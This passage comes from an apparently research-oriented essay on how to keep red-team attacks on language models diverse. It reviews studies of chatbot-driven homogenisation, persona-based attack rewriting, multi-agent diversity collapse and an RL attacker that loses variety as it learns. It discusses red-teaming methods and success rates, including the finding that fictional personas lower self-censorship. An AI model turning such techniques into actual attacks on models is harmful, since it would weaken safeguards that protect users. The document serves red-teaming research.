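ChatGPT users also tended to type similar prompts, so the chatbot may not have caused all of the overlap. A red team could easily make the same mistake if everyone pastes the organisers' briefing into the same chatbot and asks for attacks. The shared briefing and the shared assistant would then reinforce each other, making the attacks more alike.

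Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared students' ideas for new products with ideas from chatbots. A program scored how similar each pair of ideas was in meaning. The average similarity was 0.22 for the students' ideas and 0.41 for GPT-4's, or 0.43 when the prompt included examples. With the later GPT-4o, asking for each idea in a new session sharply reduced diversity. That setup resembles a team whose members each consult the chatbot alone.

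A pool of ideas drawn equally from four models made by several companies scored 0.763 for diversity (1 minus the average similarity), almost the same as the students' 0.773. The best of the four models scored 0.756 alone and the worst scored 0.682, so mixing models gained little over using the best one and would mainly help an organiser who didn't know which to choose. Giving a model varied personas or design constraints also made its ideas more diverse, but adding a random Shakespeare sonnet to the prompt had much less effect.

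### When the assistant joins in

Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, tested whether it matters what people use the assistant for. They asked 644 native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. Some worked without AI. Others could take metaphors from a chatbot, and a third set wrote their own metaphors but could use the chatbot's suggestions to explain them. The researchers measured how close each metaphor was to the average of the others on the same topic, so lower scores mean more variety:

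| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI suggested explanations only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Metaphors became more alike when the chatbot supplied ideas, but not significantly so when it only helped explain them. Without AI, non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied than native speakers'. This difference was no longer detectable when the chatbot supplied ideas, but the reduction was not statistically significant.

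For a red team, this suggests having people think of their own attacks before using a chatbot to reword or translate them. Individuals may still prefer to take the chatbot's ideas. In the experiment, raters found metaphors more apt and better explained when the chatbot had supplied ideas, even though the whole collection was less varied. A contest that scores each red-teamer separately could create the same conflict between individual scores and the variety of attacks overall.

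In *AI-Augmented Brainwriting*, Shaer, Cooper and colleagues (2024) had 16 design students in five teams write at least six ideas each on a shared online board before asking GPT-3 for more. The students wrote 97 ideas themselves, took 29 from GPT-3 and developed 22 with it. The researchers sorted the words in the students' ideas into 20 topics and those in GPT-3's ideas into 21, and 12 topics matched between the two sets.

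GPT-3 therefore seems to have added nine topics, but some were groups of words such as "cm" and "diameter", which aren't evidence of a new kind of idea. Half of the 16 students said GPT-3 had broadened their view of the problem, and five found it repetitive or uncreative. No teams spent the extra time thinking without GPT-3, so the study can't show whether the students would have reached as many new topics by themselves.

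Other designs have increased variety. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) compared a chatbot that asked people questions with one that gave them suggestions. People who answered questions had more diverse ideas, and their ideas became more diverse after the conversation. Gilbert and colleagues (2024) had over 800 people read ideas from ChatGPT or from earlier participants and then write one of their own. Those who saw many AI ideas didn't have more creative ideas individually, but their ideas were more diverse as a group.

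The apparent conflict with the toy experiment may come from a difference in task. Participants in the toy experiment could submit what ChatGPT gave them, while Gilbert and colleagues had people read a set of ideas before writing their own. Their comparison group also read other people's ideas, which can itself cause fixation. An assistant may therefore do less harm when it gives people ideas to think about than when it gives them finished attacks. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which ChatGPT users each had more ideas, but their ideas were more alike across the group because the chatbot proposed similar ones to different people.

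### Invented personas for red-teaming

If a shared assistant makes people's ideas more alike, one remedy might be to have it imitate many different people. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) introduced a program that rewrites existing attacks as an invented person might. Its success rates were up to 144.1 per cent higher than those of RainbowPlus, a program that varies attacks by risk category and style.

In an expanded version of the work, also called *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested personas against six models. Some runs used one persona throughout, and others generated new personas to suit each attack. The diversity score depends on how many words the attacks have in common, with higher scores for less repetition:

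| Personas added to RainbowPlus | Attack success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| One political strategist | About 21% | 0.553 |
| One historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| One stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| One yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Many generated experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Many generated ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Three of the four single personas reduced diversity. A single persona works like a shared briefing, since every attack uses the same character's vocabulary and concerns. Both sets of generated personas increased diversity, which suggests that an organiser who uses personas should give people different ones.

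The historical revisionist had the highest success rate but lower diversity than RainbowPlus alone. The generated users had the highest diversity but succeeded only slightly more often than RainbowPlus. Rewording the same request raises the diversity score, so the score is only a rough measure of coverage.

Deng and colleagues then let 11 practitioners write their own personas and edit the resulting attacks. Participants spent about ten minutes working by hand, ten with RainbowPlus-style categories and 30 with personas. Some of the rewritten attacks surprised them, and they said they wouldn't have thought of them, even though they had written the personas. Several found that the suggestions helped them break out of repetitive patterns.

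All but one participant wrote a persona based on themselves. People were more reluctant to pursue harmful content in the first person than through a fictional character. Using a fictional character might therefore reduce the self-censorship seen in the brainstorming experiments, because a red-teamer can attribute an unpleasant request to somebody else.

Participants who made more edits had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). Both correlations are very uncertain because there were only 11 participants, and each extra edit may have given someone another chance to succeed. Everyone also used the three methods in the same order, so practice could explain why they did well with personas. The researchers didn't measure whether participants' attacks became more or less alike, which an organiser would need to know to judge coverage.

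One practitioner noticed that most of the rewritten attacks sounded like an outsider describing a group rather than a member speaking. Deng and colleagues also found that some generated personas were stereotypical. A persona can change the wording of an attack without supplying experiences like those the Korean students drew on when they attacked stereotypes about their own universities.

### Groups of AI agents

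Organisers could also replace a human team with several AI agents that talk to each other. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss and write research proposals. For each arrangement, they collected 1,000 proposals on 20 topics. Their main measure, the Vendi score, estimates the effective number of different ideas in a set. A set of ten proposals would score from 1, if all were identical, to 10, if all were completely different.

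Groups of agents playing junior researchers without a leader scored 8.08 for the diversity of their proposals, while groups playing experts from different fields scored 4.65. Groups with a senior leader also produced similar proposals. Seniority alone doesn't explain this similarity, because when all the agents discussed as equals, those playing senior researchers had more diverse ideas than those playing juniors.

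The low score for simulated experts from different fields is poor evidence against mixed human teams. In the main experiments, every agent ran on the same model, so agents playing a pharmacist and an engineer drew on the same knowledge. A real pharmacist adds knowledge that the rest of the team lacks.

Larger groups of agents produced only slightly more diverse ideas. Chen and colleagues report that the Vendi score per agent fell from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven. Multiplying by the number of agents gives total scores of about 3.1 and 3.3, so adding four agents contributed the equivalent of only about 0.2 distinct ideas.

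Working separately increased the diversity of agents' ideas, as it does in human groups. Agents that wrote down ideas before seeing anyone else's started with more diverse ideas than those in the standard discussion. Dividing agents into subgroups also led to a rise in diversity midway through. Agents presumably don't fear embarrassment or forget ideas while waiting to speak, so reading one another's contributions may be enough to narrow a group's ideas, though fear and waiting may still matter in people.

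### Attackers that learn from success

Repeated feedback can also make a single attacker less varied. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), an AI attacker received a reward only when an attack succeeded, and training made the rewarded kinds of attack more likely. A defending model learned from the successful attacks at the same time.

Tava measured the average difference in meaning between attacks aimed at the same harmful behaviour and compared it with the difference before training. In three training runs, the attacker kept 63, 61 and 63 per cent of its original variety. Its first-attempt success rate against the original defender rose from at most 4 per cent to between 58 and 85 per cent. An organiser who looked only at success would have missed the loss of variety.

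In two runs, variety rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its original level before it declined. Attacks also grew longer, and longer attacks tend to look more alike on this measure. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the attacker had kept 68 to 72 per cent of its variety. Near-duplicates made up at most 21 per cent of attacks at the end, so the attacker hadn't just learned to repeat one text. But one of seven broad strategies grew from 14 to 63 per cent of successful attacks.

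Tava decided when to stop training after seeing some of the results, so the results may look more certain than they are. The experiment also didn't include an attacker rewarded for novelty, so it can't show how much variety such rewards would preserve.

Human contestants also reuse templates when organisers reward success, as in the Gray Swan competitions. But people may try something new out of curiosity or for fun, whereas this attacker was rewarded only for success.

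### From simulated red-teamers to people

Simulations let researchers compare many arrangements while keeping the attacker the same. At the pace of STAR's red-teamers, people would need about 4,300 hours to hold 22,500 conversations. Anyone who tried several briefings would also carry ideas from one to the next, whereas a simulation can begin each test with no memory of the others. Researchers can therefore use simulations to choose two or three briefings worth testing on people, using little human time.

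Simulation is much less reliable for predicting how varied people's attacks will be. Dong and Yakura built a persona for each of their 644 writers, including age, education, native language and political views, and had three models write metaphors as those people. Every simulated collection was less diverse than every human one, even the one from writers who had taken ideas from a chatbot. The best model's metaphors were 75.3 per cent as diverse as those of people working without AI.

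Having the models write in the personas' native languages narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Making the models' output more random also increased diversity, but at the one setting well beyond the usual limit, about one word in seven was gibberish. These results come from short metaphors rather than attacks, and newer models may do better. Still, if simulated red-teamers are also too similar to each other, they will overstate how redundant a human team would be.

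An organiser could then recruit too few people. If a simulated pharmacist behaves like Ana despite having a different job title, the simulation will estimate that hiring a pharmacist reveals about 0.4 extra failures, instead of the 2.5 in the theory section's example.
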